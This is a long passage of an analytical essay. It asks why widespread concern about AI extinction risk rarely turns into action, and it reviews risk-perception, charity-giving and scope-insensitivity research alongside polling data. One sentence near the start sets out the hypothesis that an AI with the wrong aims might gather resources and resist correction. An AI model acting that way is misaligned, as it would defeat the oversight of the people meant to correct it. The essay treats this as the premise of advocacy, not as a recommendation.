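# Why abstract catastrophic risks fail to motivate action, and how AI safety advocacy has responded

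## How people judge risk and what counts as acting on it

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to persuade the public, officials or companies to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Most people already tell pollsters that they are worried about AI, but very few do anything about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a similar majority. Yet Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition for a binding federal safety law, had 29,455 signatures in late October, about one for every 9,000 US adults. One petition is a poor measure of everything people do, but even a hundred petitions of that size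 would account for only about 1% of adults.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts with companies' efforts to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Engineers train these systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and have no reliable way to confirm what aims the training has produced. A system with the wrong aims and more ability than its operators might gather resources and resist correction, since both help with almost any aim. People could also use such a system to build weapons or seize power. Specialists disagree widely about the odds. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer on most versions of the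 question was a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and more than a third of respondents gave 10% or higher.

### Dread and the unknown

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) defines risk in the technical sense as an expected value, the likelihood of a bad event multiplied by the severity of its consequences. This works for car crashes, where insurers have both numbers. Both are hard to estimate for a new technology, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts this difficulty with the alternative of using rating scales to measure risk as people perceive it.

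Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed this alternative, the psychometric paradigm, in the 1970s. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they and two colleagues had volunteers in Oregon rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether scientists understand the danger, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. When people rate a hazard as hard to control, they usually also rate it as dreadful and likely to kill. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few composite scores, can therefore reduce the ratings to two scores with little loss of information. Slovic used it in *Perception of Risk* (1987) to map 81 hazards. One score, "dread risk", combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and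 benefits. The other, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

Dread mattered most to laypeople. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected yearly deaths much more closely. In one ranking of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth.

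Slovic's hazards did not include AI, but extinction by AI would probably fall in the same corner of his map as reactor accidents and radioactive waste. It would kill everyone without their consent, and nobody could stop it once it was under way. Until then, the owners of a few companies would collect the gains. The mechanism is new and invisible to the public, and specialists disagree about it. The paradigm therefore predicts alarm and a demand for regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll found both, with 86% of adults saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

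The fit is a little weaker than it looks, because Slovic's maps plot averages over many respondents, which hides how much individuals differ. Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the standard scales explain only about a fifth of the variation in how risky individuals judge a hazard to be. Respondents can also say on a rating sheet that they want strict regulation without doing anything to bring it about.

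### Feelings, examples and distance

Judgements of risk are also linked to judgements of benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that across gene technology, nuclear energy and other fields, people tend to see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as less beneficial. Yet something can be both useful and dangerous, as strong medicines often are. Slovic and colleagues explained the pattern by the affect heuristic, in which people derive both judgements from one overall good or bad feeling. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) by telling participants about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. People who read that nuclear power had large benefits then rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. A larger replication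 by Emir Efendić and colleagues found the same negative link, except that stressing low benefits did not make people see more risk.

People's opinions about extinction from AI may therefore rest partly on their feelings about how current AI affects them, even if that experience has taught them nothing about superintelligence. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator has a reason to dislike AI and may rate all its dangers higher, while a contented daily user may rate them all lower.

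In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein, Elke Weber, Christopher Hsee and Ned Welch argued that fear at the moment of decision can differ from a person's calm estimate of the danger, and that behaviour then tends to follow the fear. Fear responds to vividness and nearness and only weakly to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, published the same year, Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a short, painful shock. The median was $7 when the chance of the shock was 1%, and $10 when it was 99%. To avoid losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. If people respond to extinction as they do to the shock, raising someone's estimate of its probability from 1% to 10% may barely change how afraid they are. And if they can't picture the event, they may feel little fear to begin with. Fear also depends on what people think they can do. *The Threats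 of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) adopts an account in which fear arises when a threat seems high and the ability to cope seems low. Research on fear appeals examines whether frightened people then act or look away.

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described another shortcut, availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that their respondents thought accidents, which make the news, killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed some fifteen times as many. Nobody can recall an example of extinction by AI, because nobody would survive one. Films depict it, but the theory does not predict whether they make it easier to imagine or lead people to treat it as fiction.

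Psychological distance is how far off an event seems in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, argued that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Human extinction caused by AI fits the theory awkwardly, because it would happen everywhere and to everyone, and so should feel near in place and social closeness. It is also less distant in time than it used to be. Resistbot's September 2026 petition *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* repeats an insider's warning about the end of this decade. But extinction can still seem unlikely, and people tend to expect harm to fall on others. According to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, more people worry about AI's effect on employment overall than about its effect on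 their own livelihoods. It is also unclear whether reducing the distance would help. Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed the climate evidence in 2023 and concluded that most people already see climate change as close, and that making it seem closer does not reliably get them to act.

Taken together, these theories can fit almost any survey result, because high dread predicts alarm while distance and a lack of precedent predict indifference. Choosing whichever theory suits the data explains nothing. The theories conflict less if they apply at different moments. Dread matters when a pollster asks about human survival, because the respondent only has to judge a risk that someone else has raised. In ordinary life, whether people think of the risk at all depends on examples and feelings. On this reading, people can be sincerely alarmed when asked and still rarely think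 about the matter otherwise. If so, worry should be high when surveys ask about the risk directly and low when they ask people to name a problem themselves, which can be tested.

### Are rare catastrophes especially neglected?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that several well-documented errors are likely to distort thinking about extinction. People who live through small floods treat them as the upper limit of what to prepare for, and nobody has lived through an extinction. People also barely adjust their concern to the number of victims, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. They are also less likely to respond to a possible danger when others ignore it. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were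 filling in forms. 75% of students who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People who see everyone else seeming calm about AI are in a situation somewhat like that of the students sitting with the actors.

Yudkowsky extrapolated from studies of floods, seabirds and smoke, none of which involved extinction. Some of the biases in the chapter also lead people to overestimate risks. Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but makes it feel more probable (the conjunction fallacy), so a detailed scenario of AI takeover should seem more likely than a vague one.

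In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener examines how institutions handle disasters too rare to learn from. In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, the harm recurs, so communities can learn from it and write rules. The public neglects rarer disasters because no examples come to mind and because enormous numbers of victims numb people. The threat of a lawsuit also cannot deter a company from causing a catastrophe that would leave no courts, or damages too large for anyone to pay. Wiener therefore predicted that experts would worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of the pattern with nuclear power.

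Public opinion on AI does not fit Wiener's argument neatly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were already concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. The lack of a precedent has not stopped people from worrying when a pollster raises the subject. The argument better explains why politicians feel so little pressure.

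### An explanation without bias

It is also possible that most people are judging the matter reasonably well. Suppose a million Americans each give 20 hours, worth $500 apiece, to a campaign that lowers the chance of extinction from 5.0% to 4.9%. With 8 billion people alive, the campaign prevents

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8 million deaths in expectation.

US regulators value a prevented death at something like $10 million. For the 340 million residents of the United States alone, the benefit is then

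340,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.4 trillion,

against a cost of $500 million. As a collective purchase it is an extraordinary bargain.

If everyone contributes equally, one participant's 20 hours lower the risk by 0.001 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in a billion. If she values her own life at $10 million, that protection is worth one cent to her, but contributing costs her $500. Had she stayed at home, she would have kept the $500 and received almost the whole benefit. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a benefit goes to everyone whether or not they helped to produce it, large groups of sensible people will produce too little of it.

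The calculation comes out differently for someone who cares about strangers, because her share of the campaign prevents eight deaths in expectation, a remarkable return on 20 hours. Even if she thinks the campaign's effect is a thousand times smaller, her share is still worth $80,000 by the regulators' figure. But if she thinks a slowdown is as likely to hand the lead to a less careful developer as to make anyone safer, the expected value is around zero however large the stakes are. Distrust can also discourage people from acting. Brookings describes broad support for regulation among people who trust neither technology companies nor governments to carry it out effectively, and such people can favour a law but see little point in asking for one. Psychologists would say they lack efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would work and that one is able to take it.

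Free-riding holds back every mass movement, so by itself it cannot explain why AI has drawn so much less action than nuclear weapons did. Tens of millions of people vote, even though a single vote has little influence on the result. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to protest against nuclear weapons, although each of them had as little influence over the outcome as a person worried about AI has now. Those protesters could point to Hiroshima, and they also had local organisations and a one-word demand, "freeze". A single case cannot show which of these mattered most.

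### Five outcomes

It helps to distinguish between awareness, concern, salience, public action and elite behaviour, because a campaign can succeed at one and fail at another.

Awareness is whether people have heard of the risk. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys, found that awareness of AI in general was rising but uneven. Concern is whether people tell a survey that a named risk worries them, and it depends on which risk is named. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of adults were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73% who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of something other than a rogue superintelligence.

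Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important, and it can be low even when many people are very concerned about the issue. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveyed 3,554 US adults for the Pew Research Center in July 2026 and found that 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. When the researchers asked half the sample to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, 2% gave an answer about technology or AI. These results would fit with people worrying about AI when prompted but seldom otherwise, though the question about concern was about the economy, not extinction.

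Measures of salience are sensitive to how the question is asked. When the other half of the sample chose from a list, the share naming the economy rose from 27% to 47%. AI was not on the list. An October AP-NORC survey, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, while 85% counted the economy. Respondents to that survey could pick several issues, and there had been a lot of news about AI in September, so the difference between 2% and 35% should not be read as a trend.

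Public action covers anything that takes some effort, such as signing a petition, writing to a legislator, donating, marching or changing one's vote. Even firm intentions only partly carry over into action. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that intentions shifted by an average of 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. General concern about AI is much vaguer than an intention, so presumably even less of it leads to action. Voters also need a party that represents their concern, but Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agree with neither party on AI policy. Other worries may also displace concern about AI, if people have only a finite pool of worry.

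Elite behaviour, meaning what legislators, officials and company leaders do, depends partly on what they believe voters care about. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April 2026 which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% put AI or data centres in their top three, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. A legislator with advisers like these has little electoral reason to spend time on AI, whatever the polls on extinction show. But a minister can act on a private briefing while the public pays no attention, and a company can rewrite its safety policy because its engineers threaten to leave. A campaign can therefore succeed without reaching the public.

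### Showing that a campaign caused a change

A campaign caused a change if the change would not have happened without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. Two widely reported open letters about AI risk came out in 2023, but ChatGPT also became widely known that year, and newspapers began to cover AI every day. An advocacy group that claims credit for the increase has to explain why the share was no higher in 2026, after three more years of campaigning.

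YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Better chatbots reached both groups, so they cannot alone explain why concern rose only among liberals. Party politics and a message that persuaded only liberals are both obvious possible explanations, but these figures are not enough to tell them apart.

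Small effects are also hard to detect in national polls. The AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults had a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points, so the margin on a difference between two such surveys is about 5.5 points (3.9 × √2). A campaign that reached one adult in ten and changed the minds of a fifth of them would be very successful by the standards of political persuasion, but it would move the national figure by only two points, well within that margin.

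Random assignment deals with most of this. If researchers show a message to a randomly chosen half of their participants and then find more concern in that half, the message caused the difference. But participants in such studies are paid to attend to the message, and researchers usually measure their opinions within minutes. In a convincing test, researchers would follow up weeks later and record something people did, such as whether they wrote to their representative. Campaigners could also randomly choose which towns or districts to work in first and compare them with the rest.

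None of this helps much with elite behaviour, because there are too few governments and AI companies to randomise. The evidence is closer to the kind historians use, such as a bill whose wording matches an advocacy group's draft, a dated record of a meeting, or an official who describes a change of mind and gains nothing by admitting it. The order of events is weak evidence on its own, because a company that announces new safety rules a week after an open letter may have been working on them for months. The date of the first internal draft is therefore more informative than the date of the announcement.

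## Identifiable victims, large numbers and human extinction

The best-known psychological explanation for inaction on large, abstract dangers comes from experiments on charity. The identifiable-victim effect is the claimed tendency to help one specific person more readily than unnamed or statistical victims, but much larger experiments have since failed to find it. If the effect were strong, warnings about extinction would be much less likely to motivate people, because they concern eight billion deaths and no specific victim. A related claim, that people hardly respond to the number of victims, has held up better.

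### From statistical lives to a girl in Mali

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted how people respond to identifiable victims and to unidentified ones. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will send in a flood of small donations. But if hospitals will decay without a sales tax, causing a few more deaths, hardly anyone will weep or write a cheque. Schelling called the hospital deaths statistical because nobody can say in advance who will die.

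The contrast is difficult to test, because a name or a photograph also reveals the victim's sex, age and looks, and donors may be responding to those. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided the problem by revealing nothing about the victim. In a laboratory game, students who had kept a $10 stake could share it with a student who had lost theirs by drawing an unlucky card. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others knew that they would draw it immediately afterwards. The 39 who drew first gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who drew afterwards gave $2.12. The researchers then asked 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh to give up to $5 towards a house for a poor family. Donors who read that the charity had already chosen the family gave $2.93 on average, and those who read that it would choose one later gave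 $2.33.

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov suspected that the effect depends on there being only one victim. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (2005), they told 247 students about either one sick child or eight. Saving the one child or all eight required the same sum, 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. Students offered an average of 84 shekels for a single child when they had the child's age, name and photograph, but 47 for a single anonymous child. For eight children, they offered 43 with names and photographs and 44 without. In a further experiment, participants also felt the most distress about the single identified child, which suggested that emotion was behind the larger gifts. But the averages were noisy. Students who learned only a single child's age offered 26 shekels, for no obvious reason.

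Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people would treat victims more consistently if they thought harder. Experimenters at a university in Pennsylvania paid people $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and an envelope for donations. One version of the letter contained statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger.

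In one experiment, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. In another, 165 participants first either solved arithmetic problems, meant to put them in a calculating frame of mind, or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". The average gifts were as follows.

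| Before reading the letter | Gift to Rokia | Gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic problems | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Both the lesson and the arithmetic roughly halved gifts to Rokia, and neither significantly changed gifts to the statistical victims. Adding the statistics to a letter with Rokia's photograph had a similar effect. In an experiment with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 when the letter featured only Rokia, $1.14 when it gave only the statistics, and $1.43 when it included both. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought can weaken sympathy for an individual without creating sympathy for large numbers of people. If they are right, advocates who explain the scale of a catastrophe may make their audience less generous than if they had left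 the scale out.

### Larger experiments find almost nothing

Each group in the lesson experiment had about 30 members, and their gifts varied widely. The standard deviation was $2.10 for Rokia without the lesson and about $1.74 elsewhere, so the standard error of the difference between two groups was roughly

√(2.10²/30 + 1.74²/30) ≈ $0.50.

A difference must be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, which here means about $1. If the true difference were 20 cents, an experiment of this size would nearly always miss it, and the rare significant result would exaggerate the effect at least fivefold. When researchers publish only their significant results, the literature fills with exaggerated effects.

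In 2016, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. If donations had a standard deviation of $2, identifying the victim would raise them by about 20 cents on average. The three largest studies in the pool found effects close to zero. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same studies, correcting for journals' preference for statistically significant results. The correlation fell to 0.002, equivalent to less than one cent on the same scale, and the data were about 15 times more probable if the effect does not exist than if it does.

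Maier and colleagues also repeated part of the work on Rokia online, using hypothetical money. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original paper and classes it as failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained 0.0% of the variation in hypothetical donations, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) also failed to find the effect when they repeated the experiment with sick children in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions, sixteen times as many as in the original experiment. They used the original photographs, slightly distorted to protect the children's identities, and gave the children common American names. Participants offered around $3 of an imaginary $5 whether there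 was one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and faces. They offered somewhat less when the researchers described the children as Russian, so the experiment could detect a small bias.

Photographs and stories of victims seem to affect people's feelings, but they may not increase donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with a total of 7,996 participants. Most of the studies asked about Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. In the first, people offered an average of $64 when the appeal included a picture of one of the children and $73 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the girl's name, her age and a story about her parents did not raise donations either, although identifying information changed how people said they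 felt. In a study about childhood cancer, a letter from parents to a child who had died drew smaller offers than a plain description of the hospital's work. A campaign that tests its advertisements by asking viewers how moved they were could therefore choose a less effective one.

Defenders of the effect can object that most of the retests used hypothetical money, which people give away freely. This is fair for the rerun of the Rokia experiments, because the original participants had five real dollar bills. It cannot explain the failed retest with the sick children, because the experiment that Majumder and colleagues repeated also used hypothetical money. However, they changed the response scale. The Israeli students in the original could name any sum, but the Americans in the retest could offer at most $5. In one condition 36% of the Americans offered the full $5, which left less room for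 a photograph to raise the average.

In 2014, Tine Lesner and Ole Rasmussen reported a similar result with real donors. A charity posted appeals to nearly 26,000 of its past donors, and the letter about one identifiable person did not raise significantly more than the letter about statistical victims. Small and Loewenstein did find an effect with real money outside the laboratory, in their house-building appeal, but they tested about a hundredth as many people, and the result was on the borderline of statistical significance.

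Another defence is that the effect appears only in some people or circumstances. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that participants in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but those in a good mood did not. In *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018), P. Sol Hart, Dan Lane and Sedona Chinn found no difference between appeals about one person and appeals about a group in two experiments with about 2,000 participants. They suggest that people's analytical skills and motives for giving may explain the conflicting results. These are reasonable hypotheses, but researchers can nearly always find some difference between an experiment that found an effect and one that did not. Mood is also a doubtful explanation, because an appeal about a dying child is unlikely to put people in a good mood. If a bad mood were enough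 to produce the effect, most of the retests should have found it.

Famous cases in which one child's story was followed by large donations do not show on their own that people gave because the victim was identifiable. In 1987, the public sent more than $700,000 to help Jessica McClure, a toddler trapped in a well in Texas. In 2015, after newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian toddler, donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for refugees multiplied within days and then fell back within weeks. But many other named children were in trouble in 1987, and hardly anyone sent them money. Editors choose stories like these two because they are gripping, and weeks of coverage reach millions of people who would never have heard of a statistic.

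On this evidence, a name and a face probably make people feel more but give about the same amount. Nobody appears to have rerun the Rokia experiments on a large scale with real money handed over in person, so there may still be a modest effect in that setting. Even so, the lack of a named victim is a poor explanation for why so few people act on AI risk. If campaigns about named victims of chatbots succeed, it would be a mistake to credit identifiability alone, because those victims' families also have lawsuits and a company to blame.

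### Eight children for the price of one

The standard example of scope insensitivity, the failure to adjust concern to the number of victims, comes from William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked Americans in the early 1990s what their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers, and what they imply for each bird, were:

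| Birds saved | Household would pay | Per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the amount people would pay to save them rose by only a tenth. Daniel Kahneman's explanation was that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and their feelings about that picture determine how much they would pay. This is close to the affect heuristic, and it implies that the number of birds has almost no effect on the amount.

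Economists who use such surveys to value nature have objected to the example. The questionnaire also told people that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so anyone thinking about the health of the species had little reason to give different answers. Exxon paid for the research while facing claims over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and stood to gain if courts distrusted surveys of this type. Richard Carson reviewed the literature in 1997 and found that people in most studies would pay more for larger benefits. People are therefore rarely completely indifferent to numbers, but the amount they will pay often rises much more slowly than the number of victims.

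The experiments on sick children also suggest scope insensitivity. Kogut and Ritov's students offered 47 shekels to save one anonymous child and 44 to save eight, even though the same drug fund would have saved them all. Majumder and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference between one child and eight. They note that this is peculiar, since eight deaths ought to concern people more than one. Their retest is evidence against the identifiable-victim effect and, allowing for the $5 limit, for scope insensitivity.

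People become more sensitive to numbers when they have something to compare them with. In a method called unit asking, researchers first ask what a person would give to help one child, then what they would give to help the whole group. Moche and colleagues found that this raised the average offer for a group of 20 kindergarten children from $47 to $90. Many people seem to care about the difference between one child and twenty, but not to think about it when they see only the larger number.

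Paul Slovic proposed a more general account in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), an essay on why governments and publics tolerate genocide. He borrowed the term "psychic numbing", which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used for survivors of Hiroshima. In one version, each additional death adds less to people's total concern. Suppose, for illustration, that concern about N deaths is the square root of N. The first death then raises concern from 0 to 1, but raising it from 100 to 101 takes another 201 deaths, from 10,000 to 10,201. In Slovic's bleaker version, total concern eventually falls as the toll rises, and people feel less for a crowd than for one person.

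The claim that concern falls as the number of victims rises is less secure than the claim that it levels off. If concern fell, the eight children should have received less than the one child, but in the largest test they did not. Evidence that concern levels off depends on how researchers pose the question. In a 1997 paper, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people preferred saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 lives in a camp of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues reran two of the experiments in 2021, in *Numbing or sensitization?*, and Majumder and colleagues cite the retest as a reason for caution about the original. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, proposed that identifying victims and increasing their number affect donors through different mental processes, so the findings about numbers could hold even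 if the identifiable-victim effect does not, or vice versa.

### When the victims are everyone

These theories do not clearly predict how people would respond to the risk of extinction. One explanation for the special status of a single victim is that saving her solves the whole problem, because she is one out of one. Small and Loewenstein reviewed earlier experiments in which the proportion of a group at risk mattered more than vividness did. Extinction would kill all eight billion people, so by this measure it should move people as much as a child trapped in a well does. If it came soon, we would also know who most of the victims were. The square-root curve, however, predicts near indifference to the last few billion deaths.

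In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit into a survey. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. A large majority ranked the first as the best and the last as the worst. The researchers then asked this majority whether the step from no deaths to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to 100%, or the reverse.

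Someone who counts only the people alive today will choose the step from nobody dying to 80% dying as the worse one, since it kills 6.4 billion people and the remaining step kills 1.6 billion. On the square-root curve the two steps count as 80,000 and about 9,400, so numbing makes the first step seem even worse relative to the second. The answer reverses if future people matter. Survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to establish the study of existential risk, has estimated that humanity could have 10¹⁶ or more future lives. By that count, the second step loses over a million times more lives than the first. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

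The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the scenario. The table gives the share who judged extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
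| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors would eventually build a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most participants, then, did not judge human extinction uniquely bad until something drew their attention to the future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the thought of so many deaths had occupied participants' attention. A larger share judged extinction uniquely bad in the sterility version, where nobody dies, and in the zebra version, where only zebras die. The difference for sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample.

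Participants read in the reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, and that extinction would rule this out. This came close to giving them the answer, yet half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not change their view. They may have believed that harm to living people matters most, which is a respectable moral position, not a bias. People are also not indifferent to humanity's survival as such. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that participants preferred a future with a million people at a time for 300,000 years to a shorter future with a larger population.

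Among people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest this judgement may be a key motive for working on the problem. But they recruited these participants through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and through related social media groups. Many of them had probably come across Parfit's argument there, so the belief could as easily be a result of joining the movement as a reason for joining.

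This also limits how much the survey can explain about public inaction. A person who thinks the death of eight billion people is only slightly worse than the death of 6.4 billion still has an overwhelming reason to prevent both. Participants in another of the surveys felt strongly that humanity should prevent extinction, and on average they rated funding for extinction prevention as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care.

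### Sixth out of eight

People give human extinction less priority when they have to rank it against specific issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, ran five studies in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In one with 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

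The average hides a lot of disagreement. Extinction's ranks had a standard deviation of 2.73, by far the largest on the list. Random placement among the eight positions would have given about 2.3, so the answers must have clustered towards both ends. Apparently, a fair number of people ranked extinction first or close to it, and even more ranked it near the bottom.

Low estimates of the danger do not explain the ranking. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. When the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority, the median answers were 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. With eight billion people alive, a 30% threshold means that extinction would not become the top priority until the expected death toll reached 2.4 billion. That looks like scope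 insensitivity on a very large scale, though many people struggle with probability questions and few would have had a threshold in mind before they were asked.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by adapting unit asking. They first asked some of their 1,000 participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become society's top priority. The city question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Participants also divided limited resources between extinction and everyday issues on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

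In the final experiment, about half of 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its severity. Of those trained, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method in the questions that followed. Their priorities were almost the same as the untrained group's, at −0.69 and −0.68, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% against 12%. Prompting people to calculate did not increase support for the larger cause, as with the donors who did arithmetic before reading about Rokia.

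The researchers' figures don't fit well with one of their explanations, that these priorities are relatively fixed. The untrained participants in March 2023 leaned towards everyday issues by 0.68 points, but the corresponding group in January had leaned towards extinction by 0.54. Both groups came from the same recruitment website and used the same scale, and events are unlikely to have moved opinion that far in two months. Small differences in the questionnaires may have mattered more than either intervention, which would suggest that many people have no settled view on the subject. The researchers also asked about extinction in general, with AI as one example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, and they did so before the surge of attention to AI in 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of where people would now rank AI on its own.

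When asked whether humanity could do anything to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly, 92% of participants said yes. The median participant thought that the world spends 2% of its income on preventing extinction and ought to spend 11%. But when people rated who could meaningfully reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7, governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and ordinary citizens 3.0. The low score for citizens suggests that many participants felt they could do little themselves, even though they wanted the world to spend far more.

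## Whether one worry crowds out another

One possible reason people rank extinction below health care and poverty is that nearer problems have already used up their capacity to worry. Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, growing worry about one threat reduces worry about others. If this is true, AI safety advocates are competing for people's worry with the cost of living and with campaigners against AI's current and near-term harms, such as job loss, bias and danger to children. The largest tests have found little evidence for the hypothesis. People seem to run short of attention rather than worry, which is a different problem for advocates.

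### Fourteen farmers

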